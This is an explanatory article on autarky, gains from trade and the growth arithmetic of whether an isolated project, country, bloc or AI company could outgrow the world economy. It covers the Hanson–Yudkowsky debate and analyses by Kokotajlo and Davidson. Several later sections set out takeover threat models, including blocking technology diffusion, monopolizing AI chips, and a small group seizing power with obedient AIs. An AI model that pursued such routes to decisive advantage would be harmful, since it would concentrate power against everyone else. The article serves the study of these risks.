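# Autarky costs and why isolated projects rarely outgrow the world economy

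## What autarky, gains from trade and outgrowing the world mean

An economy is in autarky when it exchanges no goods with anyone outside it. The term usually describes countries, but a firm, a laboratory or a bloc of allies can also cut itself off. Under full autarky, ideas do not cross the border either. A closed economy forgoes the gains from trade, which are the extra real income an economy has because it trades. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018) frame these gains as the amount American consumers would pay to stop a proposed wall that would keep every import out of the United States.

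An economy outgrows the world when it grows faster than everyone else combined for long enough to produce more than half of world output. The possibility matters for artificial intelligence because it affects whether one project could come to dominate. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), the economist Robin Hanson described a "local singularity", in which a small group improves its technology so quickly that it takes over everything. He doubted this would happen because the group would have to do without the worldwide division of labor. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, treats growth as a possible peaceful route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination.

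### Specialization and comparative advantage

Trade makes people richer partly because it lets each of them specialize in fewer things. Specialists who work near one another get better at their specialty, and Hanson observes that this benefit vastly outweighs the seemingly extravagant cost of shipping parts and materials around the world.

Trade also brings a less obvious gain, which remains even when one side is better at producing everything. David Ricardo (1817) gave the classic example in the chapter *On Foreign Trade*. In England, a certain quantity of cloth takes the labor of 100 men for a year, and a certain quantity of wine takes 120. In Portugal, the same quantities take 90 men for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal can still gain from trading with England, even though it needs fewer workers for both goods.

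Suppose England and Portugal each want one unit of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England needs 220 man-years to make both and Portugal needs 170, or 390 in total. If England makes both units of cloth and Portugal both units of wine, they need 200 and 160 man-years, or 360 in total, to produce the same goods. When they swap a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, each has what it wanted, and England has saved 20 man-years and Portugal 10.

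The saving comes from what each country gives up. An extra unit of wine costs England 1.2 units of cloth, because the 120 men could have been weaving, while it costs Portugal only about 0.89. Portugal is therefore the cheaper source of wine, reckoned in cloth, and England is the cheaper source of cloth, reckoned in wine. Economists say that each has a comparative advantage in that good, and any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine leaves both better off. (Reading the four numbers as labor per unit follows James Mill, who wrote in 1821, as Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage*, point out. The arithmetic holds whatever Ricardo himself had in mind.)

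The better producer's gain also depends on its partner's size. If Portugal became a hundred times as productive in both goods, with the same workforce, it would still gain from trade. But it would now use a hundred units of cloth, of which England could supply at most 2.2, so Portugal's saving would drop from about 6 percent of its labor to well under 1 percent. A country that is much better at everything may therefore lose less by giving up trade. The example also leaves out goods that the better producer cannot yet make at all. Forethought points to semiconductors, whose essential production steps are spread over so many countries that none could take on the whole chain without a massive short-term loss of productivity.

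### Nonrival ideas and spillovers

Cloth is a rival good, because if a tailor in Lisbon cuts up a bolt of it, a tailor in London cannot have it. A method of weaving is nonrival, because any number of weavers can use it at once. *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, uses the example of oral rehydration therapy. Somebody discovered that minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children who would otherwise die of dehydration. Although the salts are rival, the recipe can save any number of children every year without becoming scarcer.

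This has a consequence for production that Jones sets out in two lines. Write output as F(A, X), where A stands for the stock of ideas and X for all the rival inputs, such as buildings, workers and materials. To double output, a firm can build a second factory identical to the first, and it need not invent the product again:

F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)

If the stock of ideas doubles as well, output more than doubles:

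F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X)

Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per worker. One more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made anyone with a computer more productive. So a small country with access to the world's ideas can draw on the same stock as a large one. A country that seals itself off has only the ideas it already had and those its own people later discover.

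*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989) called technology a "nonrival, partially excludable good". Inventors can use patents or secrecy to keep others from using their work, but seldom completely. The benefit that reaches people who did not pay for the research is called a knowledge spillover. For example, a rival might buy a new product, study it and reach a competing design sooner. *International Technology Diffusion* (Keller 2004), a survey of the evidence, reports that foreign sources of technology account for 90 percent or more of productivity growth in most countries. This figure mainly describes followers, because most countries do little research. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies paid for about 84 percent of the world's research and development. A country or firm at the frontier would presumably depend less on others than the typical country does, but we can't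 infer how much less from the 90 percent figure.

Spillovers also take time and money, even when nobody is hiding anything. Part of any technology is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Keller cites a study of multinational companies in which transferring technology to their own subsidiaries accounted for almost 20 percent of total project costs on average.

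### The four flows

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, distinguish goods, which travel along cargo networks, from ideas, which travel along communication networks. Each can move in or out, which gives four flows that an economy or project can close separately. Goods in are the machines, materials and energy it buys. Goods out are what it sells to pay for them. Ideas in are other people's papers, patents, methods and know-how, including what a newly hired expert brings. Ideas out are its own discoveries that spread to others.

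Secrecy directly stops only the outward flow of ideas. A company that keeps its designs secret can still buy equipment, sell its product and read its competitors' published papers. Autarky stops goods from moving in or out, and full autarky stops ideas both ways too. So proving that autarky is ruinous would not show that secrecy is, and a secretive firm's success is little evidence of how an isolated firm would fare.

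Goods and ideas can move separately in practice. Rivera-Batiz and Romer note that when the first overland routes to China opened in the Middle Ages, transport cost so much that trade in goods had little economic effect, yet travelers brought back the principle of the magnetic compass and the formula for gunpowder. Goods can also arrive without the ideas behind them. Keller calls importing a foreign machine a relatively weak form of diffusion, because the manufacturer that buys it can use the technology but may not know how to make another.

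Usually, though, goods reveal some of the ideas behind them. To separate goods from ideas in their model, Rivera-Batiz and Romer had to assume that nobody can reverse-engineer imported goods. Forethought doubts that anyone could prevent this for chips, phones or robots. It adds that customers who buy access to an AI model over the internet can train their own models on its outputs, and that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with the computation spent on each answer. A project that wants to keep its ideas secret may therefore also have to withhold some of its products and forgo the revenue from them.

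### Level and growth rate

Isolation might lower an economy's level of income or its growth rate, and much of the dispute is about which. Take an economy growing at 3 percent a year. If closing the border lowers its income by 8 percent but leaves growth unchanged, it will be 8 percent poorer than it would have been, both next year and in a century. (For the United States, 8 percent is the top of the range of estimates that Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review, most of which hold technology fixed.) Now suppose closing the border instead lowers the growth rate by one percentage point. Hardly anyone would notice in the first year, but the loss would reach 8 percent after a little over eight years, and after a century the economy would be 37 percent of the size it would otherwise have been.

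In two models by Rivera-Batiz and Romer, the way research works determines whether trade in goods raises long-run growth or only the level of output. In the first, researchers build on earlier ideas. When two identical economies start to trade goods, output rises, but long-run growth does not change until ideas flow between them as well. In the second, research needs equipment and gets no help from earlier ideas, and trade in goods alone raises growth permanently, by as much as a complete merger of the two economies would. Rivera-Batiz and Romer think neither model describes research completely. The difference is also hard to see in data, because a change in level can take years to complete and looks like a change in growth in the meantime.

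### The arithmetic of outgrowing the world

Fast growth does not by itself change anyone's share. Forethought gives the example of the United States and the United Kingdom: if one economy is eight times the size of the other and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size, whatever the rate is. What moves shares is the gap between growth rates. Let U be the output of some unit, a country or a project, and R the output of everyone else. Then

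U/R at time t = (U/R at the start) × e^(gap × t)

where the gap is the unit's growth rate minus the rest's. The unit produces half of world output when U equals R. If it begins with 1 percent, the ratio starts at 1 to 99, and the time to reach half is ln(99), about 4.6, divided by the gap. At a gap of 7 percentage points that takes about 66 years. At a gap of 100 points it takes under five.

| Starting share of world output | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 7 points | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 100 points |
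|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 345 years | 99 years | 23 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 230 years | 66 years | 15 years | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 110 years | 31 years | 7.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 25% | 55 years | 16 years | 3.7 years | 1.1 years |

The rates here are continuous, so a gap of 100 percentage points multiplies the ratio by about 2.7 each year. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every fifteen years over the twentieth century, a continuous rate of about 4.6 percent. If the world grows at that pace, a unit with a 7-point lead has to grow at nearly 12 percent a year for two generations, and one with a 100-point lead has to nearly triple every year. Forethought also considers the move from half of world output to 99 percent, which takes as long as the move from 1 percent to half.

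People discuss growth gaps of this size because AI could bring unusually fast growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models and find that full automation of production would dramatically raise the growth rate. But if it raises everyone's rate by the same amount, shares of world output don't change. The formula also holds the gap constant. Under superexponential growth, where the percentage growth rate rises over time, a leader's gap could widen as it pulled ahead.

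By the same formula, the effect of isolation depends heavily on whether it lowers the level of output or the growth rate. A one-time loss of output only postpones the date when a unit outgrows the world. With a 7-point growth lead, losing 8 percent of output delays that date by about fourteen months, and losing two-thirds delays it by nearly sixteen years. With a 100-point lead, losing two-thirds delays it by only about thirteen months. A loss of growth reduces the lead itself. If isolation takes 3 points from a 7-point lead, the time needed rises from 66 years to 115, and if it takes all 7, the unit never outgrows the world.

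Cutting off any of the four flows can change one side or the other of that subtraction. Cutting off incoming goods or ideas tends to slow the project's growth, and so does cutting off outgoing goods, because the project loses the revenue. Cutting off outgoing ideas tends to slow everyone else, who must discover for themselves what they would have copied. A project that isolates itself completely does both, and the gap widens only if the rest of the world loses more growth than the project does.

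## The case that an open world economy outgrows any isolated project

Skeptics think isolation nearly always slows a project's growth more than it slows everyone else's, so the project's share of the world economy shrinks. Robin Hanson has argued this since *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he wrote in 1999 and revised in 2001. He wrote it for people who, like him, expected enormous technological change within a century. Hanson thought they shared a bias toward picturing future technologies and societies as far more independent of the rest of the world than they were likely to be.

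### The examples in "Dreams of Autarky"

Hanson suspected that the bias came from human evolution. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used, so depending on strangers across the world is new and feels unnatural. This might explain why futurists would make such a mistake, but whether it is a mistake depends on the technologies, which Hanson examines one at a time in most of the essay.

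Space colonies would differ from the European settlement of the Americas, to which futurists had long compared them. European settlers could farm much as they had at home, and few of them went until the move cost about as much as moving within Europe. A space colony could import only a tiny fraction of its materials from Earth. Hanson pointed out that hardly anyone wanted to build self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, even though these would be easier to build than colonies in space.

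He also discussed a proposal by Eric Drexler, an early advocate of nanotechnology, for a refrigerator-sized factory that could make almost any consumer product from a few chemicals. At the time, manufacturing accounted for about 15 percent of GDP, and its physical capital for about 5 percent. Control over individual atoms would directly cheapen only that 5 percent. To cheapen the rest, the factory would also have to check its products, manage its waste and recover from its own errors, which would require far better AI than anyone had.

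Hanson was similarly doubtful about AI with broad common sense. He guessed that software would become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. That guess now looks wrong, because a single large language model can do this. Hanson underestimated how general one program could be, but these models are not products of autarky, since developers train them on text by millions of people, using chips from a worldwide supply chain.

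The passage of the essay closest to today's debate is about a "local singularity", in which one small, fast-improving group takes over everything. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky* (1999), an email to a reader, Hanson said he found it hard to take such fears about a small laboratory or country seriously. The scenario needs a technology in which progress depends only on earlier progress in the same technology, so that a small group can keep going alone, and that progress must also be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen anything like this. Smaller chips, for example, keep getting harder to design, and the industry keeps up because a richer world can spend more on the problem. He added that isolated regions grew more slowly in the past, though he gave no figures.

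### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Hanson debated the subject with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can help improve one another and plans to spend millions improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

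The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet his team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

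Engelbart shows how little a small team may achieve even with the right big ideas, but he is a poor example of the effects of isolation because he published his plans and demonstrated his results in public. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI flabbergasting.

Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead tends to be large when competitors start with very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small when firms need inputs from one another, because some of a winner's gains then go to its suppliers, and when competitors can see and copy each other's work. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly, mainly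 because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed on these factors but added another, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement, and gave it more weight than Hanson did.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the same themes in person in 2011, and Hanson wrote another post in 2014, according to LessWrong's page on *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's posts from September and October 2026 are mostly about cultural drift and morality instead.

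### The argument step by step

Put together, Hanson's essay and posts give an argument with six premises:

1. People produce more when they specialize, and a larger group of trading partners allows them to specialize further.
2. Progress in one field depends on progress in many others.
3. Most tools become effective through thousands of small improvements by the people who build and use them.
4. A larger and richer economy can try more innovations and pay for harder research.
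5. A project that cuts itself off keeps only its own specialists, discoveries and users, while everyone else loses only what that project would have contributed.
6. No technology that the project alone controls raises its growth by enough to make up for this loss.

It follows that the isolated project grows more slowly than the rest of the world and never outgrows it.

The premises about innovation matter more than the one about specialization because they concern the growth rate, not just the level of output. Hanson wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas but speeds up as a larger economy explores more ideas. An isolated project would use up its easy ideas without a larger economy to offset the slowdown.

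The loss from isolation depends on the project's size. If a project that makes 1 percent of the world's discoveries stops exchanging ideas, it loses access to the other 99 percent, while everyone else loses access to 1 percent. If it makes 60 percent of them, it loses less than everyone else does. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, says his argument about runaway growth concerns an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and doesn't trade. Comparing what each side loses gives little reason to doubt that case.

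The last premise is the most disputed. Hanson defends it from history, saying he knows of no technology that one small group could keep improving by itself. Yudkowsky answers that an AI able to redesign itself would be the first such technology.

The argument is also weaker against secrecy than against autarky. A secretive company loses the small improvements that outside users would have made to its tools, plus the revenue from anything it declines to sell. UberTool would lose both, but it could still use the world's division of labor.

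### The cap on growth through trade

A project could avoid the costs of autarky by trading, but skeptics argue that trade would make its partners richer too. If both sides gain equally from each exchange, a project that grows by trading can't keep growing much faster than its partners once it is large.

Suppose a project produces 1 unit of output and everyone else produces 99. All growth comes from trade between them, and each exchange adds the same absolute amount to both sides.

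| Gain to each side so far | Project's output | Everyone else's output | Project's share | Growth when each side gains 1 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 100% against 1.0% |
| 10 | 11 | 109 | 9% | 9.1% against 0.9% |
| 100 | 101 | 199 | 34% | 1.0% against 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,099 | 48% | 0.10% against 0.09% |

The project starts by growing a hundred times as fast as everyone else, but its lead in growth rate shrinks as it gets bigger. Its output stays 98 below everyone else's however long they trade, so it approaches half of world output without ever reaching it. If the two sides instead start at 50 each and each gains 5, both grow by 10 percent and neither pulls ahead.

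The size of a single market similarly limits a company's growth. A carmaker that sells one in every thousand cars worldwide can increase its sales by 50 percent a year for some time, but if the market stayed the same size, it would be selling every car after about 17 years.

The Asian Tigers (South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore) grew much faster than the world in the later twentieth century and then slowed. Catching up with richer countries explains this better than the cap does, because the Tigers had less left to adopt as they caught up, and they were still a small part of the world economy when they slowed.

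The cap depends on an even split, and there is no general reason to expect one. A company that alone sells something valuable may keep most of the gain. Let s be the project's share of each gain and T the total gain to both sides so far. The project catches up with everyone else when

1 + sT = 99 + (1 − s)T, which gives T = 98 / (2s − 1)

At s = 1/2 the denominator is zero and the project never catches up, but at any higher share it eventually does. In the standard textbook case, a monopolist with constant costs charges every customer the same price, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The monopolist then gains twice as much as its customers, so s is two-thirds. At that share, the project reaches half of world output when T is 294, by which time the world economy has roughly quadrupled. If the project keeps 90 percent of the gains, T is only 122.5, and the world economy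 has slightly more than doubled.

Such terms may be hard to sustain because customers look for substitutes, competitors copy the product, and suppliers of scarce parts can demand a share of the profits. AI that speeds up invention may also speed up copying, since copiers can start from the finished product. Still, the strict cap depends on an even split, which is an assumption about bargaining power.

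A looser limit still applies, because customers won't pay more for a product than it is worth to them. Suppose the project sells something that raises everyone else's output by 10 percent, and charges the full value. At the start, the sale brings in 9.9 units and the project grows almost elevenfold. Once the project is as large as everyone else combined, the same sale makes it grow by 10 percent, and when it is three times as large, by only about 3 percent. So trade contributes less and less to a project's growth as the project outgrows its customers, even if it charges them the full value, but this limit doesn't prevent it from passing half of world output.

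Neither limit applies to growth that a project achieves at home. Suppose that one of the two halves of 50 in the earlier example would grow by 20 percent without trade and the other by 4 percent. If trade then adds 5 to each, they reach 65 and 57, having grown by 30 and 14 percent. The gap between their growth rates is still 16 points. The cap therefore holds only if trade is the main source of the leader's growth. A project with fast growth of its own could escape the cap, but to keep that up without outside help it would need the kind of self-contained technology that Hanson says nobody has yet seen.

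### What Hanson grants

Hanson accepts that all the scenarios in his essay, including autarky, could happen in principle. He expects small isolated groups to become more capable, but he thinks small groups that trade will also become more capable and stay far ahead. He doubts that people will find isolation worth what they would give up.

He also thinks growth might accelerate a great deal, as long as the world accelerates together. By his estimates, the world economy doubled every two hundred thousand years before farming, every thousand years before industry, and about every fifteen years over the last century. These changes sped up growth by factors of about 200 and 67. Another speedup of similar size would make the economy double every one to three months. In a later post he predicted from these trends that the next transition would take roughly a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, which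 quotes the post, objects that extending a trend is a weak way to predict something new. It argues that people would reason from what they know about how things work if they had to judge whether one very large nuclear bomb on New York would kill all of humanity.

Finally, the economic argument has little bearing on force, because a group that succeeded at conquest would not need to outproduce anyone first. Hanson accepts that small teams have sometimes gained disproportionate power suddenly, though he could not recall one that did so by rapidly improving its own tools. The reader who emailed him in 1999 suggested that someone could conquer most countries with even crude nanotechnology, if it let them set off small explosions in exactly the right places. Hanson replied that this vastly underestimated how hard it is to take over the world.

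## The case that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world

Hanson knew of no technology that a small group could keep improving alone, but Yudkowsky thought a mind able to improve itself would be the first. Later writers have looked for ways a leader could pull ahead more gradually. It might keep its discoveries secret, or large economies might come to grow faster than small ones.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Hanson

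In an exchange of posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky asked what the owner of a technology needs from other people to make more of it. He guessed that nobody in 1950 could have taken over the world with a modern computer, because nobody had the chip factories to make another. He thought the owner of a nanofactory, a machine that builds products atom by atom, might succeed because the machine could also copy itself without outside suppliers.

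The owner would still need people to invent new things for the machine to build. So Yudkowsky also imagined simulated human researchers, running on a computer at ten thousand times human speed. Suppose several teams have such researchers, and one team makes its own think 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before the others do. Fifty minutes is almost a year at the original speed, so that team gains about half a year of extra thinking time to find further improvements. Today, a 50 percent improvement in a laboratory chip has no effect until someone builds a new factory. An AI that improved itself in a data center might no longer need other people's ideas, but it would still need their chips and electricity.

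Yudkowsky also thought AIs would struggle to share their improvements. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that hardly any could use what another had learned. Even two copies of the same program would form different internal concepts of an apple when they first saw one, and would need a common language to compare them. An AI could therefore change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to another AI, so the benefits would build up in one place.

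Yudkowsky's claim that improvements would stay local has held up poorly. Developers can now train one model on the outputs of another, and the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American companies' training techniques for its R1 model, as Forethought notes. Yudkowsky did make an exception for drastic changes in conditions.

Yudkowsky also granted that a lead would not keep growing if most of the research a group used came from outside it. He wrote that with some technologies, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets, while with others, probably including nanotechnology, a leader gets far ahead only if the competitors stop sharing. He thought AI had "upward cliffs", discoveries so valuable that whoever made one could take over even after sharing everything up to that point. Hanson answered that such an extreme claim needed a much better argument. Yudkowsky drew heavily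 on human evolution, in which brains grew about fivefold in five million years. The human case shows that greater intelligence can have enormous effects, but it gives little evidence about whether one AI project would reach a cliff long before its competitors.

### Kokotajlo's argument from technology leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could get far enough ahead to gain the power to take over the world, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He assumed that many projects would make gradual progress, as in the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still put the chance that one project would gain that power at 30 percent or more.

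He drew on military history, noting that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thought Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. He concluded that at several points in the last 300 years, a thirty-year lead would have let a great power conquer everyone else. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take about four months to three years, and technology projects fairly often have leads that long.

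Skeptics had objected that a project could get this far ahead only by discovering more than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries, so it can pull away from its nearest competitor even if the others together discover far more. Spying and leaks would narrow the gap, but he doubted they would speed up as much as research would. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb.

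The leader in this model is secretive, but it keeps using everyone else's research, so it is not isolated. Kokotajlo was also writing about conquest rather than economic growth.

Within a few months he found a serious flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the field makes 10 discoveries a year and one project has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. By his historical argument, it needs a thirty-year lead, or 300 discoveries. If the field speeds up to 100 discoveries a year, a three-year lead would be enough, but the project's 30 secrets would put it less than four months ahead.

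A lead in time lasts if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from published research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time shrinks sharply.

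Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years, telling a reader that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be decisive during such fast progress, and that leads of this length are reasonably common today. He also thought a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

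### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson argues in his essay for Forethought that economies could behave like the two cars if they grew faster as they got larger. Today, an economy can quickly turn its output into more machines, but not into more workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Davidson means AI that automates both mental and physical work, would let an economy spend its output on more labor, which would produce more output to spend. He expects this loop to make growth superexponential, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

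In one of his examples, the leader is 50 percent larger than its rival. At 3 percent growth, the rival is about 14 years behind, and it stays 14 years behind if both follow the same path. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lag is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large.

His graphs use an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, Y:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

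Here Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. An economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Output becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), when the denominator reaches zero, so an economy that starts out larger gets there sooner. An economy that starts out growing at 3 percent a year gets there after 33 years.

Take two closed economies that produce 60 and 40 percent of world output and have the same k.

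| Time passed, as a share of the time until the larger economy's output diverges | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| 90% | 6 | 1.0 | 86% |
| 99% | 60 | 1.18 | 98% |
| 100% | infinite | 1.2 | approaches 100% |

By the time the larger economy's output goes to infinity, the smaller one's has only tripled, from 0.4 to 1.2. The ratio between two economies grows exponentially if the difference in their growth rates is constant. Here the difference keeps widening, so the larger economy pulls away much faster.

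No real economy can become infinite, so the result depends on how far growth goes before something stops it. The larger economy has to grow about 200-fold to reach 99 percent of the total. If it stopped after growing tenfold, it would have 86 percent, and the smaller economy could catch up by continuing to grow. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology, both AI labor and physical infrastructure might double within weeks, which would leave plenty of room for growth on that scale.

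### Why a leader would need more than half of world output

If none of the economies traded, the largest would eventually outgrow the rest combined, even if it started with a modest share of world output. Suppose the United States produced 25 percent of world output and fifteen closed economies produced 5 percent each. By the time American output approached infinity, each of the others would have grown by only a quarter.

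The result reverses if the other economies trade with each other, because they then grow like a single economy with 75 percent of world output. Their output goes to infinity when the United States has grown by only half. An isolated economy therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

The United States could join in the trade, but everyone would then grow together and shares would stay roughly constant. Davidson doubts that it could bargain for much better terms, because refusing to trade would shrink its share toward zero. He adds that a century of trade has not given it a majority of world output. If it had more than half of world output, its position would be much stronger, because it could outgrow the others without any deal and refuse trades that would prevent this.

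One of two ways Forethought suggests a country might pass half of world output is by leading in AI, much as Britain gained from leading the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If the United States grew eightfold relative to everyone else, it would produce about 73 percent of world output. China would reach two-thirds if it did the same. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and it started so small that it ended far short of half, so its history doesn't show that a country already producing a quarter of world output could grow as much.

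The other way is to form a bloc. Davidson puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, the United Kingdom at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. Together they produce 50.5 percent, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left. A bloc with so narrow a majority would also take far longer to become dominant. By the same equation, it would have to grow nearly 5,000-fold to reach 99 percent of world output, while the rest of the world grew about fiftyfold.

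### Self-sufficiency, diffusion and precedent

Even a country with more than half of world output would lose a lot by closing its borders, since no country can make everything it needs. For example, Davidson says the United States would have to rediscover everything that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, already knows. He imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The United States would still produce more than half of world output and could still outgrow the rest. He thinks a power-seeking government might accept the loss if output were doubling every year or every week, because the loss would be brief. It might also use the threat of a break to get a better trade deal, or reduce trade gradually so that its output never fell.

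The example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. That assumption matters more here than under ordinary growth, because in Davidson's equation an economy that loses output also grows more slowly. If a break cost the 60 percent economy two-thirds of its output and the 40 percent economy half, each would be left with 20 percent of the original total, and the lead would be gone. To keep its lead, the larger side therefore can't be much more dependent on trade than the countries it leaves behind.

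Davidson considers diffusion the most serious objection. The equation treats each economy's growth as independent of the others', but in practice followers can copy the leader's discoveries, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century.

He expects a lot of diffusion unless someone makes a large effort to stop it. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. An American company might sell advice to a German manufacturer on how to use its existing machines to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, along with the machines that build the next generation of robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturer might also keep most of the profit.

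Each sale would make both companies richer, but it would also teach other countries how to make the technology. That would reduce America's future share of world output, a loss the American seller wouldn't bear. So a government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales, which would lower its country's income in the meantime. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies for the sake of dominance. He thinks such an attempt is more likely to come from a small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AIs, or from the United States and its allies if they extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same.

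A bloc that stops trading with outsiders in order to outgrow them could also split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrew the other 49 like this, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away.

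He concludes that the leading country in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort or whether it would work.

A lead gained this way might still be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Forethought suggests that the leader could make it last by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the rest and keep that share permanently. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent could claim more than 60 percent.

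### Whether copying would speed up as much as invention

After the essay appeared, Kokotajlo argued publicly with Davidson that it overestimated how quickly technology would spread. If one country made progress a hundred times as fast as normal, Kokotajlo said, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take its products apart and learn to make them. By then, the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that if AI made inventing a hundred times as fast, it should speed up copying as much, and copying is easier because the copier starts with clues.

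How far a leader pulls ahead depends heavily on how fast others copy it. Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader. If output doubles every year, the follower has about 71 percent of the leader's output. If output doubles every month, it has less than 2 percent. But if copying speeds up as much as growth does, the delay shrinks in proportion and the follower keeps the same share of the leader's output.

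Davidson had assumed that follower countries would have AI of similar quality to the leader's, while Kokotajlo had assumed that they would have only human engineers or much weaker AI. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if countries such as Germany and Brazil had their own superintelligent workforces. He also accepted that the leader's companies would make and sell products abroad. Followers might nearly catch up, he agreed, if AI software stopped improving quickly and industry then took many years to expand.

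Davidson agreed that spying would decline once AIs replaced the people who knew the secrets, although he thought spies and hackers caused only a small part of diffusion. He estimated that if AI software were improving very fast, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. With a gap that large, he found it plausible that Germany would copy too slowly to keep up, even with help from Chinese AI.

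Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about how long the leader would stay that far ahead and how quickly it could build factories and robots. Kokotajlo thought even a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson was less confident, partly because suppliers such as ASML could demand a large share of the gains or wait for a competitor.

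Kokotajlo's position here is consistent with his earlier correction, because a lead in time shrinks when most of the leader's progress comes from research that everyone can use, but can last if the leader's own AIs do nearly all the research. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much research AI systems can do by themselves.

### The arithmetic for a single company

A company can coordinate its decisions more easily than a country can, so it is more likely to refuse sales that would help its competitors catch up. In Forethought's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all the world's mental labor.

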